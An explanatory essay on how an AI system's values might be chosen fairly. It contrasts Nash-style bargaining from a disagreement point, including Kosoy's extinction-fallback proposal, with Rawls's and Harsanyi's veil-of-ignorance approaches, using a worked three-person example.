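# Choosing an AI's values behind a veil of ignorance instead of bargaining from a disagreement point

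## Bargaining over an AI's values and the role of the disagreement point

Value alignment is the task of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to act on human values. The technical part is building systems that reliably serve whatever values their makers choose. The other part is choosing those values, and people disagree about which to choose. One way to settle the disagreement is to ask what everyone would accept in a hypothetical agreement about the system's value target, the values or principles its makers want it to serve. Economists tend to model such an agreement as a bargain in which each party knows its own interests and what it will get if the talks fail. A rival approach from political philosophy places the parties behind a veil of ignorance, where they choose without knowing who they are.

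The case for choosing an AI's values by agreement starts from doubts about finding the correct moral theory and building it in. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives two reasons for them. Each major Western theory either has strongly counterintuitive implications in some known cases or leaves too much open. And someone who found the true theory could not count on convincing others by evidence and argument, because reasonable people hold contrasting beliefs about value. Building the theory into a powerful system anyway would impose it on those who reject it, which Gabriel regards as a possible route to domination. He therefore asks how to choose principles fairly without moral agreement. The parties keep their own values and need to agree only on principles for an AI system's conduct, which they may accept for different reasons.

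The agreement has to be hypothetical because several billion people cannot negotiate with one another, and the discussions that do take place leave many of them out. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics in which the largest share came from companies and private industry, and too few came from Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia. It also seems unsafe to wait for the disagreement to disappear. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether people's values will come to coincide, expects only very limited convergence, even though people with very different outlooks already value health, wealth and autonomy, and much apparent moral dispute is really about facts. But people whose values still differ can gain from a deal. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* extends the economist's idea of mutually beneficial exchange to power struggles between groups with different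 values, such as deep ecologists and animal welfarists.

### The bargaining problem

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) introduced the standard model of a bargain. Utility is a number that expresses how strongly a person prefers an outcome, and Nash uses lotteries to define it. If a person is indifferent between getting one outcome for certain and a coin toss between two others, the utility of the certain outcome is halfway between those of the other two. The feasible set contains every combination of utilities that the parties could bring about by agreeing. The disagreement point, also called the threat point, is the combination of utilities they get if they reach no agreement, and each party's utility there is its fallback.

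Nash illustrates the model with two men, Bill and Jack, who can barter but have no money. If they fail to agree, each keeps what he has. Under Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Compared with not trading, Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5.

The Nash bargaining solution is the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. Where uᵢ(x) is the utility of option x to party i, and dᵢ is that party's fallback, it is the option x that maximises

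(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂) × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ)

among the options that leave nobody below his or her fallback. Nash treated the case of two parties, but the same formula serves for more.

Nash derived the product from three conditions that he thought any solution should meet. The parties should not settle on an option if another is better for both. In a symmetrical situation they should gain equally, which Nash reads as equality of bargaining skill. And if they would choose some option from a large set, they should still choose it when other options are removed. To prove the result, Nash sets both fallbacks at zero and rescales the two utilities so that the option with the largest product sits at (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities summing to more than 2, because some lottery between that point and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The whole feasible set therefore fits inside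 a symmetrical square with (1, 1) at the middle of its outer edge. The first two conditions select (1, 1) from this square, and by the third it remains the solution when the points outside the original set are removed.

Nash measures each party's gains from the disagreement point. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) showed that the same solution follows if we replace Nash's condition of Pareto optimality with individual rationality, which requires, roughly, that each party do better than at the disagreement point.

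When three or more parties bargain, some of them may be able to strike a deal without the rest. Ray and Vohra (2024) extend the product rule to such cases. They subtract only the disagreement payoffs from the parties' utilities, and treat what a coalition could secure for itself as a constraint on the outcome.

### Three people and three plans

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo must choose one of three value targets for an AI system, plans P, Q and R, and that no two of them can act without the third. Suppose also that their utilities are on a common scale, so that 40 for Ana means as much as 40 for Ben. Nash's rule does not need this second assumption. If Ana's numbers were all ten times as large, every product would be ten times as large and the same plan would win. Rules that add up people's utilities or identify the worst-off person do need it, because they depend on interpersonal comparison,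 which means comparing one person's utility gains or levels with another's.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Nash product, all fallbacks 0 | Nash product, Ana's fallback 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 40 | 40 | 64,000 | 24,000 |
| Q | 80 | 30 | 20 | 48,000 | 33,000 |
| R | 30 | 90 | 20 | 54,000 | 9,000 |

The example also simplifies Nash's model, which lets the parties agree on lotteries, by requiring Ana, Ben and Cleo to adopt a single plan for certain. If the three could use lotteries, a one-in-five chance of R, with P otherwise, would give them 38, 50 and 36. The product would be 68,400, which is higher than P's.

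With every fallback at 0, P wins. Now suppose Ana's fallback rises to 25, perhaps because she has access to another system that would serve her tolerably well. The plans are the same, but Q now wins and Ana gets 80 instead of 40. This happens because the product responds to proportional changes in each person's gain. Moving from P to Q cuts Ben's gain by a quarter and Cleo's by half, which shrinks the product of their two gains to 37.5 per cent of its former size. If Ana's fallback is 0, the move doubles her gain, which is too little to compensate. With a fallback of 25, her gain goes from 15 to 55, more than three and a half times as much, and the overall product rises. Q wins once Ana's fallback rises above 16.

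Ben can profit in the same way: if his fallback climbs above 10 while the others stay at 0, R overtakes P. Cleo can't profit, since P is already her best plan, but she can lose. If failure becomes worse for her and her fallback drops from 0 to −10, the products become 80,000 for P, 72,000 for Q and 81,000 for R, so R wins and Cleo gets 20 instead of 40. Ben gets 90 under R, so he would have a motive to make failure worse for her if he could.

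Changing the bargaining rule does not remove the effect. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, found that when the feasible set is fixed and one party's disagreement payoff rises, all the best-known solutions give that party more. He considered this intuitive, and it surely is as a theory of how shrewd negotiators behave.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a well-known alternative to Nash's, can serve as a check. It divides each party's gain by the most that party could gain, and makes these fractions equal and as large as possible. With only three plans to choose from, the nearest equivalent is to pick the plan whose smallest fraction is largest. When all fallbacks are 0, that plan is P, where the smallest fraction is Ben's 0.44, compared with 0.33 under Q and 0.38 under R. If Ana's fallback rises to 25, the smallest fraction under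 P becomes hers, at 0.27, so the method picks Q, with 0.33.

### A proposal with extinction as the disagreement point

Settling an AI's values by bargaining therefore requires specifying what happens if the parties do not agree. In a 2021 online forum discussion, Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, imagined a bargain among all the users of a transformative AI system, possibly every person alive at its launch, with everyone's death as the disagreement point. She considered this a natural choice, assuming that an unaligned AI will wipe people out if they do not build an aligned one. The choice guarantees that no user ends up with an outcome they consider worse than death. It also removes most of the advantage of wealth and power, since the rich and the powerful would die with everyone else.

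Kosoy saw that Nash's rule might leave some people with an outcome only slightly better than death. Her example was a notorious person to whom millions of others would like to do something unpleasant. If a million people each increase their gain by one part in 100,000 at this person's expense, the product of their gains grows by a factor of about 22,000, so the rule would accept the change even if it cut the victim's gain to a thousandth of what it was. Kosoy thought the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would do better here, because it protects whoever has the smallest fraction.

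She then proposed a bargain in two rounds. In the first round, each user bargains with a utility function that treats all the other users' experiences as if they were already exactly as that user would like them. Nobody therefore gains from interfering in other people's lives, and the users bargain over their own lives and over facts about the world that none of them experiences directly, with death as the disagreement point. The outcome becomes the disagreement point for a second round, in which the users bargain with their real utility functions and make any remaining mutually beneficial trades.

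Kosoy mentioned another possible disagreement point, in which the AI serves one user drawn at random. In the example, Ana would choose Q, Ben would choose R and Cleo would choose P, so the draw would be worth 50 to Ana, about 53 to Ben and about 27 to Cleo. None of the three plans gives all of them at least that much, so the talks would fail.

The discussion also raised the problem that people may misreport their preferences. In the example, Ana can turn P into Q just by claiming a fallback of 25. Kosoy recognised this incentive and suggested giving each user an AI lawyer to make the best possible case for that user. Users would then have no reason to lie to their lawyers, and skill in playing the game would no longer matter.

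Another participant replied that the lawyers would have the same incentive to lie as their clients. A lawyer can claim that outcomes the client would tolerate are worse than death, which rules them out as agreements and leaves outcomes the client likes better. The only restraint is the risk that no possible agreement remains. For instance, if Ana and Ben each claim a fallback of 45, Ana rules out P and R, Ben rules out P and Q, and nothing is left. Each lawyer would exaggerate until the added benefit to the client balanced the added risk, so there would always be some chance that everyone dies. A less terrible disagreement point would make failure less harmful, but the lawyers would then exaggerate more and the talks would break down more often. Kosoy granted that her remedy was not very satisfactory. She listed others, such as perfect lie detectors and learning people's values from data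 that the AI's arrival had not yet influenced, but expressed doubts about several of them.

Honest users could also block an agreement. If the fallback is extinction, a person who sincerely prefers an empty world to one that contains suffering would rate it very highly and reject nearly every plan. Kosoy expected that the procedure might have to filter out some people with extreme preferences. One participant thought filtering was unavoidable but saw no principled rule for it.

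### The complaint against fallbacks

In all of these bargains, a party does better the less it stands to lose from failure. *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, an Institute for New Economic Thinking article on the textbook theory, describes an arbitrator who divides the gains to reflect "fairly" the parties' bargaining strength. This is hard to accept as a way to choose an AI's values. Ana's fallback of 25 may come from money, luck or an early lead in technology, none of which bears on whether Q is a good way for the system to treat Ben and Cleo. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* works out the Nash solution for an even balance of power and for a balance of 80 to 20, but a shift in power doesn't make either side's values more defensible. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes a passage in which the philosopher John Rawls denied that "threat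 advantage" could be the basis of political justice.

One repair keeps the bargain but sets its starting point on moral grounds. In *Justice as Optimific Bargaining*, the parties choose their disagreement points as rights, under a moral rule, to equalise bargaining power. But the moral rule then settles much of what the bargain was meant to settle, and people who reject the rule have little reason to accept the result.

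There is a practical case for taking fallbacks into account, because a party that an agreement leaves worse off than no agreement has good reason to reject it. Kosoy reasoned this way about a minority who would refuse to share their bargaining power with future people. She wanted their support for launching the AI, and found it acceptable to let them keep their share in return. The case for the veil of ignorance starts from the unfairness of that concession. Behind the veil, Ana would have to choose among P, Q and R without knowing whether she was Ana, Ben or Cleo, so she could not use her own fallback to press for Q.

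## How a veil removes the disagreement point, and what it needs instead

The best-known veil of ignorance comes from John Rawls. He imagined an original position, a hypothetical meeting in which the parties choose principles of justice for their society's basic institutions. They know general facts about economics, politics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, values or generation. Rawls used this device instead of a bargain. *A Theory of Justice Excerpts* (2015) reproduces sections 23 and 24 of his main work, where he explains why.

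### Rawls against threat advantage

Principles of justice have to rank competing claims, and the ranking has to rest on relevant facts about people and their situation that don't depend on social position or the power to intimidate. Trial by combat also ranks claims, but it does so by force, and Rawls held that people accept principles of justice to avoid appeals to force and cunning. He therefore denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a conception of justice.

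In a footnote, Rawls applied the point to bargaining theory, using an example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite. In 1955, Braithwaite used game theory to divide playing time between Matthew, a trumpeter, and Luke, a pianist. Matthew would rather both play at once than neither, while Luke prefers silence. Failure to agree is therefore easier for Matthew to bear, and Braithwaite's method gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls pointed out that if Matthew were instead a jazz drummer who did not care whether Luke played, and Luke a violinist who played sonatas, the same method would let Matthew play as often as he liked. Matthew would get this result without money or power, only because he tolerates noise. Rawls concluded that the analysis lacks a morally acceptable status quo, and he cited Amartya Sen's view that Nash's solution has a similar defect.

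Rawls did not look for an acceptable status quo by holding another bargain about the terms of the first. Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, explains that the second bargain would need fair terms too, and so would a third. Rawls stopped the regress by working out the fair conditions through moral reflection, going back and forth between general principles and judgments about particular cases. The veil therefore rests on a moral judgment made before any agreement, as the equalised disagreement points in *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* do. But the veil's judgment is more modest, and people who disagree about how an AI system should treat them might still accept that nobody should get a better deal because of who they happen to be.

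### From three parties to one chooser

The argument assumes that the parties have the same information, want the same things and reason in the same way. Whatever persuades one will therefore persuade the others, so they all rank the options alike. Rawls inferred that we can study their agreement by asking what a single party, picked at random, would choose. He suggested imagining a referee who passes proposals and reasons between the parties, forbids coalitions and announces when they have agreed, to make the scene more vivid, though he noted that the parties don't need one.

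Rawls concluded that the parties behind the veil have "no basis for bargaining in the usual sense". A party cannot hold out for principles that favour him because he does not know which ones do. For the same reason, a group that banded together against the rest could not tell which proposal would help it.

If Ana, Ben and Cleo know who they are, Ana wants Q, Ben wants R and Cleo wants P. Since every fallback is 0, they agree only that any of the three plans beats failure. Rawls thought this was typical, and that unanimity with full information would decide only a few obvious cases. Behind the veil, all three face the same prospects. P gives a party 40 whoever she is. Q gives her 80, 30 or 20, depending on whether she is Ana, Ben or Cleo, and R gives her 30, 90 or 20 in the same order. A party who insisted on Q would get 80 if she turned out to be Ana, but only 20 if she turned out to be Cleo.

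### Whether the parties are really alike

The parties have the same information because the theorist stipulates it, and bargaining would return if even one of them learned who they were. If Cleo alone recognised herself, she would know that P gives her twice as much as either alternative, and she could refuse to agree to anything else.

A clue that all the parties share causes a different problem, because it can let them agree at the expense of people who are absent. Rawls's parties still have no reason to bargain with one another, but they know that they are contemporaries, and he admitted that this lets them favour their own generation by agreeing unanimously to save nothing for later ones. To prevent this, he had to add further assumptions, such as a requirement that the parties choose principles they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

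Giving the parties the same aims is harder. People who knew their own values would disagree behind the veil much as they do without it, and there are two main ways to prevent this. The economist John Harsanyi used a thin veil, which hides only the chooser's identity. The chooser still has complete knowledge of everyone's desires, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains. All the parties can then share the aim of doing well as whoever they turn out to be.

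Rawls used a thick veil, which also hides people's values and the particular facts about their society. Without knowing their values, the parties would have nothing to pursue, so he assumed that they want primary goods, which are useful for almost any plan of life, such as liberties, opportunities and income. He conceded that some people may find, once the veil lifts, that they do not want more of these goods, perhaps for religious reasons, but replied that nobody would have to accept a larger share.

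Scanlon, in *Rawls' Theory of Justice*, points out that the theory needs both a list of things everyone wants and at least a rough ranking of bundles of them, such as a certain income with certain liberties. It must be rational for people to prefer the higher-ranked bundle whatever their values. Kis argues that primary goods cannot be neutral between people's differing preferences and that Rawls's contract fails as a result. The parties would still agree even if Kis is right, because Rawls gives them all the same aim. But Ben would have less reason to care what they agreed on if the goods they pursued suited Ana's way of life better than his.

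Equal rationality does not guarantee the same ranking either. Suppose the payoffs in the example are incomes. A cautious party might take the certain 40 under P, while a bolder one might risk getting 20 under R for the chance of 90, and both could be rational. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, therefore has the veil hide the parties' attitudes to risk as well, so that no one's special liking or dislike for taking chances affects the choice of principles. The parties then need some other way to choose under uncertainty. Harsanyi's method leads them to the option with the highest average, and Rawls's leads them, roughly, to the one with the best minimum. The argument for a single chooser is compatible with both methods, because it shows that the parties will agree but not what they will agree on.

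Critics have questioned how much agreement on these terms is worth. The philosopher Gerald Gaus, whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* (1996), holds that a theorist can get a single answer only by abstracting away the differences in people's standards, which were the original problem. Parties who resembled real people would agree that some contracts are better than none but still disagree about which is best. Ana, Ben and Cleo are in that position before the veil comes down. The entry also reports an argument that parties with diverse perspectives may find better rules than parties to whom the theorist has given a uniform perspective, because diverse parties can divide up the intellectual work.

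Gaus's objection seems stronger against a thick veil than against a thin one. People need a procedure for choosing an AI's value target because their values differ, and a thick veil hides those values from the parties. Behind a thin veil, the chooser still takes everyone's values into account and knows how a deep ecologist or an animal welfarist would judge each plan. But the differences reappear when the chooser has to weigh one person's utility against another's.

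Scanlon compares Rawls to an arbitrator who separates the contending parties and tries to get them to agree on principles for settling disputes like theirs. The arbitrator wants an agreement but also has views about which considerations good principles should ignore, and designs the ground rules with both aims in mind. Rawls was open about designing his conditions to get the solution he wanted. Scanlon does not think this makes the argument viciously circular, since it was not obvious in advance that our judgments about particular cases would fit our general ideas about cooperation. But it does mean that the parties' unanimity is weak evidence for the principles they choose, and that any support for those principles has to come from the conditions.

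### What happens to the no-agreement outcome

Rawls kept a no-agreement point, which he called general egoism. Under it, everyone does whatever he judges most likely to further his own aims. The parties would be left with general egoism if they reached no understanding. Rawls does not include it among the conceptions of justice they can choose from, because it does not rank competing claims and leaves the result to force and cunning. He thought they could obviously do much better for themselves by choosing one of those conceptions.

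Failure therefore remains possible behind a veil, where it is one more option for the chooser to rank. If Ana has a fallback of 25 and the others have 0, the options are as follows.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Q | 80 | 30 | 20 | 43.3 | 20 |
| R | 30 | 90 | 20 | 46.7 | 20 |
| No agreement | 25 | 0 | 0 | 8.3 | 0 |

R has the highest average and P has the highest minimum, as they would if Ana's fallback were 0. Her fallback of 25 shifted Nash's bargain towards Q, but here it affects only the last row. Ben and Cleo get nothing in that row, so Ana's fallback would have to exceed 140 for it to have the highest average, and even her favourite plan gives her only 80. The row could not have the highest minimum however large her fallback was, because Ben and Cleo would still get nothing.

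Ben also loses his motive for making failure worse for Cleo. Behind the veil, lowering her fallback makes the last row less attractive but doesn't change how the plans rank. A designer would also have less need to choose the right catastrophe as the disagreement point, a choice that mattered a great deal in Kosoy's proposal.

A chooser behind the veil may still prefer no agreement if the outcome without one is good enough. Suppose that each of the three people could get 45 without an agreement. A chooser who looks at the minimum would then reject all three plans, which seems right, since P gives everyone only 40 and each of the other plans leaves someone with 20. A chooser who looks at the average would still pick R, which gives Ana and Cleo less than 45 each. They would have cause to object when they learned who they were.

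Social contract theories before Rawls often started from a state of nature, a condition without government. In John Locke's version, people know everything about themselves, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rich and powerful could then use their threat advantage until most people rationally gave up their political rights. Rawls had a further reason for not measuring people's gains from such a fallback. He thought nobody becomes a rational adult outside some society, so it makes no sense to ask which part of a person's benefits from society exceeds what they would have had in a state of nature. This argument doesn't carry over well to an AI's value target, because people were living without the system before anyone built it, and Ana's 25 is a definite amount that she could really have. The case for a veil here has to rest on the complaint that her fallback is a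 bad reason to give her more.

### The price in interpersonal comparisons

The veil removes fallbacks from the comparison between plans, but it requires the interpersonal comparisons that bargaining models can do without, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the social contract notes. Nash's choice does not depend on the scale or level of Ana's figures. If we add the same number to her utility u and her fallback d, her gain is still u − d.

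The average and the minimum are less robust. If we decide that Ana's figures were on half the proper scale and double them, Nash's rule still selects P, with all fallbacks at 0. But the averages become 53.3 for P, 70 for Q and 56.7 for R, so the highest average moves from R to Q. If we instead keep her original scale and lower all her levels by 30, perhaps because we had overestimated how well her life would go under every plan, her fallback also falls to −30. Her gains stay the same, so Nash's rule still selects P. Every average falls by 10, so R still has the highest. But the minimums become 10 for P, 20 for Q and 0 for R, so the highest minimum moves from P to Q.

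| Change to Ana's figures | Nash, original fallbacks 0 | Highest average | Highest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | R | P |
| Doubled | P | Q | P |
| Lowered by 30 | P | R | Q |

Averaging therefore requires comparable units. We have to know whether ten more units for Ana matter as much as ten more for Ben, but we don't need to know which of them is better off. Maximin, which picks the plan with the highest minimum, requires comparable levels, because we have to know who is worst off. A change of scale can change maximin's choice too if it alters the levels enough. If we multiplied Ana's figures by 0.4, she would get 16 under P, 32 under Q and 12 under R, and Q would have the highest minimum.

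Maximin needs less in one respect, because only the order of people's levels matters once they are on a common scale. If we replaced each figure in the original example with its logarithm, P would still have the highest minimum, but the highest average would move from R to P. Rawls counted this as an advantage of his difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Once we have identified the worst-off position, we need to know only which arrangements are better or worse for someone in it, not how far that person trails the others. He pointed out that utilitarianism requires measuring the size of people's gains and losses and matching different people's scales.

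In practice, we may be able to compare people's utilities only roughly. In the example, Q has a higher average than R if one unit of Ana's utility counts for more than 1.2 units of anyone else's. Suppose we know only that the right figure is between a half and two. R has a higher average than P across that whole range, so we can discard P, but we can't tell whether Q or R is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Sen with the general point that incomplete comparisons may narrow down the options without picking one.

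Rough comparisons also give people something new to lie about. Behind the veil, Ana gains nothing by overstating her fallback, but if the chooser relies on what real people report about themselves, she can gain by overstating how strongly she feels. Exaggerating her figures by a quarter is enough to give Q the highest average, which gets her 80 instead of 30. Under maximin, she can instead understate all her levels by 25, which makes Q win and gets her 80 instead of 40. Neither lie changes the outcome under Nash's rule, as long as she adjusts her reported fallback in the same way as her other figures.

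One reason to accept interpersonal comparisons in place of a disagreement point is that better information about how people fare could make the comparisons more accurate. Even perfect information about Ana's fallback would not answer the complaint that it is a poor reason to give her 80. Rawls was wary of relying on such comparisons, since he thought they may themselves reflect moral views, bias or self-interest, and that the habit of making them does not show that we understand their basis. Even so, he did not regard them as the main objection to utilitarianism. He thought the controversy about them tends to obscure the question of whether to maximise happiness in the first place.

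His own solution was to compare people's shares of primary goods instead of their satisfaction. He described this as, in effect, an agreement to compare people's situations only by things they all normally need. The measure is public, and Ana could not improve her position by claiming stronger feelings. But it ignores what people manage to do with their shares. Two people might have equal liberties and incomes under an AI system that gives no weight to wild nature, even though one cares about little else.

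The parties could also keep satisfaction as the measure and adopt rules for comparing it between people. Rawls considered rules based on psychological laws that would predict a person's satisfaction from characteristics such as the strength of their desires, their abilities and the goods they enjoy. People with the same characteristics would count as equally satisfied, and each party could then treat anyone's satisfaction as possibly their own. Rawls objected that such parties would have no fundamental aims of their own to protect and would accept as their good whatever the rules assigned to them.

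### Whether identical parties can make an agreement

If one person's choice can stand in for everyone's, it is unclear why the result should count as an agreement. Hampton (1980), in *Contracts and Choices*, argues that no contractual agreement on Rawls's principles occurs in the original position, and that none ought to. She thinks Rawls uses the language of contract but selects his principles by another procedure.

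Kis describes consensus as a kind of agreement without bargaining. In a compromise, people with conflicting interests find a trade that benefits them all. In a consensus, people share an objective or have goals they can pursue together without trade-offs. The veil moves Rawls's theory from compromise to consensus, so the people behind it can still be said to agree. But Hampton could reply that a consensus among people who cannot differ is still just one person's conclusion repeated.

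Rawlsians answer that the parties jointly commit themselves to the conclusion they share, and that this commitment limits what they can choose. Rawls held that we can agree to fewer things than we can rationally choose. Someone who gambles alone may fully intend to recover the losses if the gamble turns out badly, but someone who makes an agreement has to accept the result, and agrees in good faith only if they have reason to believe they will be able to accept it. The agreement in the original position is also final.

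In the example, a lone chooser could pick R for its high average while planning to work against it if she turned out to be Cleo. A party to an agreement could not do this, because before accepting R she would have to believe that she could live with it as Cleo, at 20. Whether she could depends on what a life at 20 is like. She could still agree to R if such a life means going without some luxuries, but if it means losing her freedom so that Ben can have 90, Rawls would doubt that anyone could agree to R in good faith.

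This reply gives agreement a role, but it doesn't refute Hampton's claim about how the parties select principles. We could give a single chooser the same instruction, to pick only what they could honour in every position. The instruction is reasonable because there are other parties. If an AI system will act on the chosen values for a long time, Ben will want Cleo to promise not to try to undo R later, and she has good reason not to promise this lightly.

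## If every position is equally likely: Harsanyi's route to average utilitarianism

Behind a thin veil, the parties know what everyone wants but not who they will turn out to be, so they need a way to compare plans whose results depend on their identity. In brief discussions, William Vickrey (1945) and Harsanyi (1953) independently suggested treating this uncertainty as a lottery in which every identity is equally likely. Harsanyi concluded that an impartial chooser would pick the option with the highest average utility. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, reconstructed the argument to identify every assumption it needs.

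Vickrey imagined someone deciding which of several economies to join. She knows the incomes in each, has an equal chance of receiving any of them, and judges them by her own tastes. Mongin points out that people with different attitudes to risk would then rank the economies differently. He also doubts that someone who keeps her own tastes is being impartial. Such partiality would be a serious flaw in a procedure for choosing an AI's value target. For example, a chooser who cared nothing for wild land might judge a deep ecologist's life to be comfortable under a plan that destroyed that land.

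From 1955, Harsanyi required the chooser to imagine having other people's tastes as well as their circumstances. His impartial observer has an equal chance of being each person and judges each position by that person's preferences.

### From a lottery over people to an average

The observer compares positions such as "being Ana under plan P". With three people and three plans, there are nine positions. She also has to compare lotteries over positions, because adopting a plan means entering such a lottery. If she adopts R, she has a one-in-three chance of being each of Ana, Ben and Cleo under R.

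Harsanyi assumed that the chooser's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. She can rank any two lotteries, her rankings are consistent, and a small enough change in probability never reverses a strict preference. The most important axiom is independence. If she prefers one lottery to another, she still prefers it when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Given these axioms, we can assign a number to each position so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value, which is the average of its positions' numbers weighted by their probabilities.

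The acceptance principle ties these numbers to real people. When the observer compares being Ben under P with being Ben under R, she must prefer whichever Ben prefers. Her numbers for Ben's positions therefore rank the plans as he does, and can serve as his utilities. If there are n people and uᵢ(x) is the utility of plan x to person i, the value of x to the observer is

V(x) = (1/n) × (u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x))

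This is the average utility. Harsanyi held that the moral point of view is that of an impartial observer, so the plan she prefers is also the morally better one.

The example shows where the averaging comes from. The best of the nine positions is Ben's under R, at 90, and the worst is Cleo's under Q or R, at 20. The axioms imply that any position in between is as good for the observer as some lottery between the best and the worst. A position worth 40, for example, is as good as a 2/7 chance of the best and a 5/7 chance of the worst. Once we replace every position with its matching lottery, each plan gives her an overall chance of getting the best position, and she prefers the plan with the greatest chance.

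| Plan | Chance of the best position if she is Ana | If she is Ben | If she is Cleo | Overall chance | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 6/21 | 40 |
| Q | 6/7 | 1/7 | 0 | 7/21 | 43.3 |
| R | 1/7 | 1 | 0 | 8/21 | 46.7 |

R wins, even though the observer has a two-in-three chance of ending up worse off than under P. Choosing R could be reckless if the figures were incomes, but they are utilities, which already account for the observer's caution. If she preferred the position rated 40 to a gamble with a 2/7 chance of the best position and a 5/7 chance of the worst, that position should have been rated above 40.

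### Where the equal chances come from

Harsanyi said little in defence of equal chances. He equated impartiality with not knowing one's position, and then equated not knowing it with having the same chance of each. Mongin finds neither step compelling and thinks the second is especially easy to criticise. It relies on the principle of insufficient reason, associated with Laplace, which assigns equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour any possibility. Many people who think rational choosers should always use probabilities reject this principle and hold that a chooser may start with any probabilities. Rawls thought nothing the parties know gives them objective grounds for equal chances.

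Unequal chances can change the outcome. If the observer gives herself a 40 per cent chance of being Ana and 30 per cent of being each of the others, the expected values are 40 for P, 47 for Q and 45 for R, so Q wins. If she instead gives herself a 60 per cent chance of being Cleo and 20 per cent of being each of the others, P wins with 40, against 34 for Q and 36 for R.

Mongin developed a version of the theorem that does not assume equal chances. He infers each observer's probabilities from her preferences, using a standard method from decision theory, and finds that she ranks options by a weighted average in which each person's weight is her probability of being that person. The weights are no longer arbitrary, but they will usually be unequal and may differ between observers.

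Equal chances could instead express a moral requirement that everyone count equally. Mongin replies that this puts the equal weights into the premises, so the argument no longer derives them from ignorance. That is a fair criticism of a proof of utilitarianism, but it seems less damaging to a procedure for choosing an AI's values, because the designers can set the odds and would find it hard to justify odds that made Ana count for more than Cleo. The equal weights would still depend on the moral judgment that everyone should count equally, which someone could reject without being irrational.

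### A similar formula without a veil

In 1955, Harsanyi reached a similar formula without using a veil. His aggregation theorem starts from people who know who they are, and from an overall ranking of the options, which might be the one that an AI system acts on. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the premises. Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the expected-utility axioms, and so does the overall ranking. The overall ranking also respects unanimity: a lottery that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better for someone. It follows that the overall ranking must match a weighted sum of people's utilities:

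U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Even such modest premises lead to a weighted sum, because departures from one conflict with preferences that everyone shares. Leaving Cleo aside, suppose one option gives Ana 80 and Ben 20, while another gives Ana 20 and Ben 80. A coin toss between them is worth 50 to each, so both prefer it to getting 40 each for certain. Now suppose the overall ranking scores each outcome by whoever gets least, and each lottery by the expected score of its outcomes. The toss then scores 20 and the certain option 40, so the ranking places the certain option higher even though Ana and Ben both prefer the toss.

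The theorem leaves the weights open. With equal weights, R has the highest total. Counting Ana double has the same effect as doubling her scale, so Q comes out highest. If Cleo counts three times and the others once, P is highest with 200, against 170 for Q and 180 for R. The premises therefore don't determine which plan to adopt. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* adds an impartiality axiom, under which swapping people's places makes no difference. But equal weights mean little unless different people's units can be compared, which any average requires.

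The plan with the highest total utility also has the highest average utility when the number of people is fixed, but it may not when plans affect how many people there will be.

### How alignment researchers use the theorems

The aggregation theorem suits people who design AI systems, because its premises look like minimal engineering requirements: the system should choose consistently and should not act against what everyone wants. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that alignment researchers usually rely on the theorem when they argue that an AI system should follow people's aggregate preferences. They cite Critch and Russell (2017) and Demski (2018) as examples. Harsanyi's veil argument can then supply the equal weights.

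As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, this use of the theorem requires everyone to have the same beliefs about the facts. People often disagree about what an AI system will do, so their unanimity can be misleading. Ana might favour a plan because she expects it to protect a forest, and Ben because he expects it to open the forest to builders. At least one of them is wrong, so their agreement is a poor reason for the system to prefer the plan.

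Developers also combine preferences in practice, though not in the way Harsanyi proposed. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a model on people's judgments of its outputs, usually pooling the judgments of many people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that this pooling is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking. If first place is worth two points, second place one and last place none, and tied options share their points, then Ana, Ben and Cleo give P 4 points, and Q and R 2.5 each. P wins because the points reflect that Ben ranks R first but not how strongly he prefers it. Harsanyi's theorem therefore doesn't justify pooling the data this way.

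Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to preference aggregation partly because people's answers to a developer's questions may not reflect what is good for them or what they think is right. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, without considering whether it should. If most of the people who label a model's outputs don't notice a kind of discrimination, averaging their answers will train the model to overlook it too. They also argue that a single system that tried to satisfy humanity's aggregate preferences would require an impossibly large computation and would risk concentrating enormous power, and that no developer who could realistically build it would have an incentive to. Finally, they doubt that people's preferences are complete enough to represent as utilities, or comparable enough to add up.

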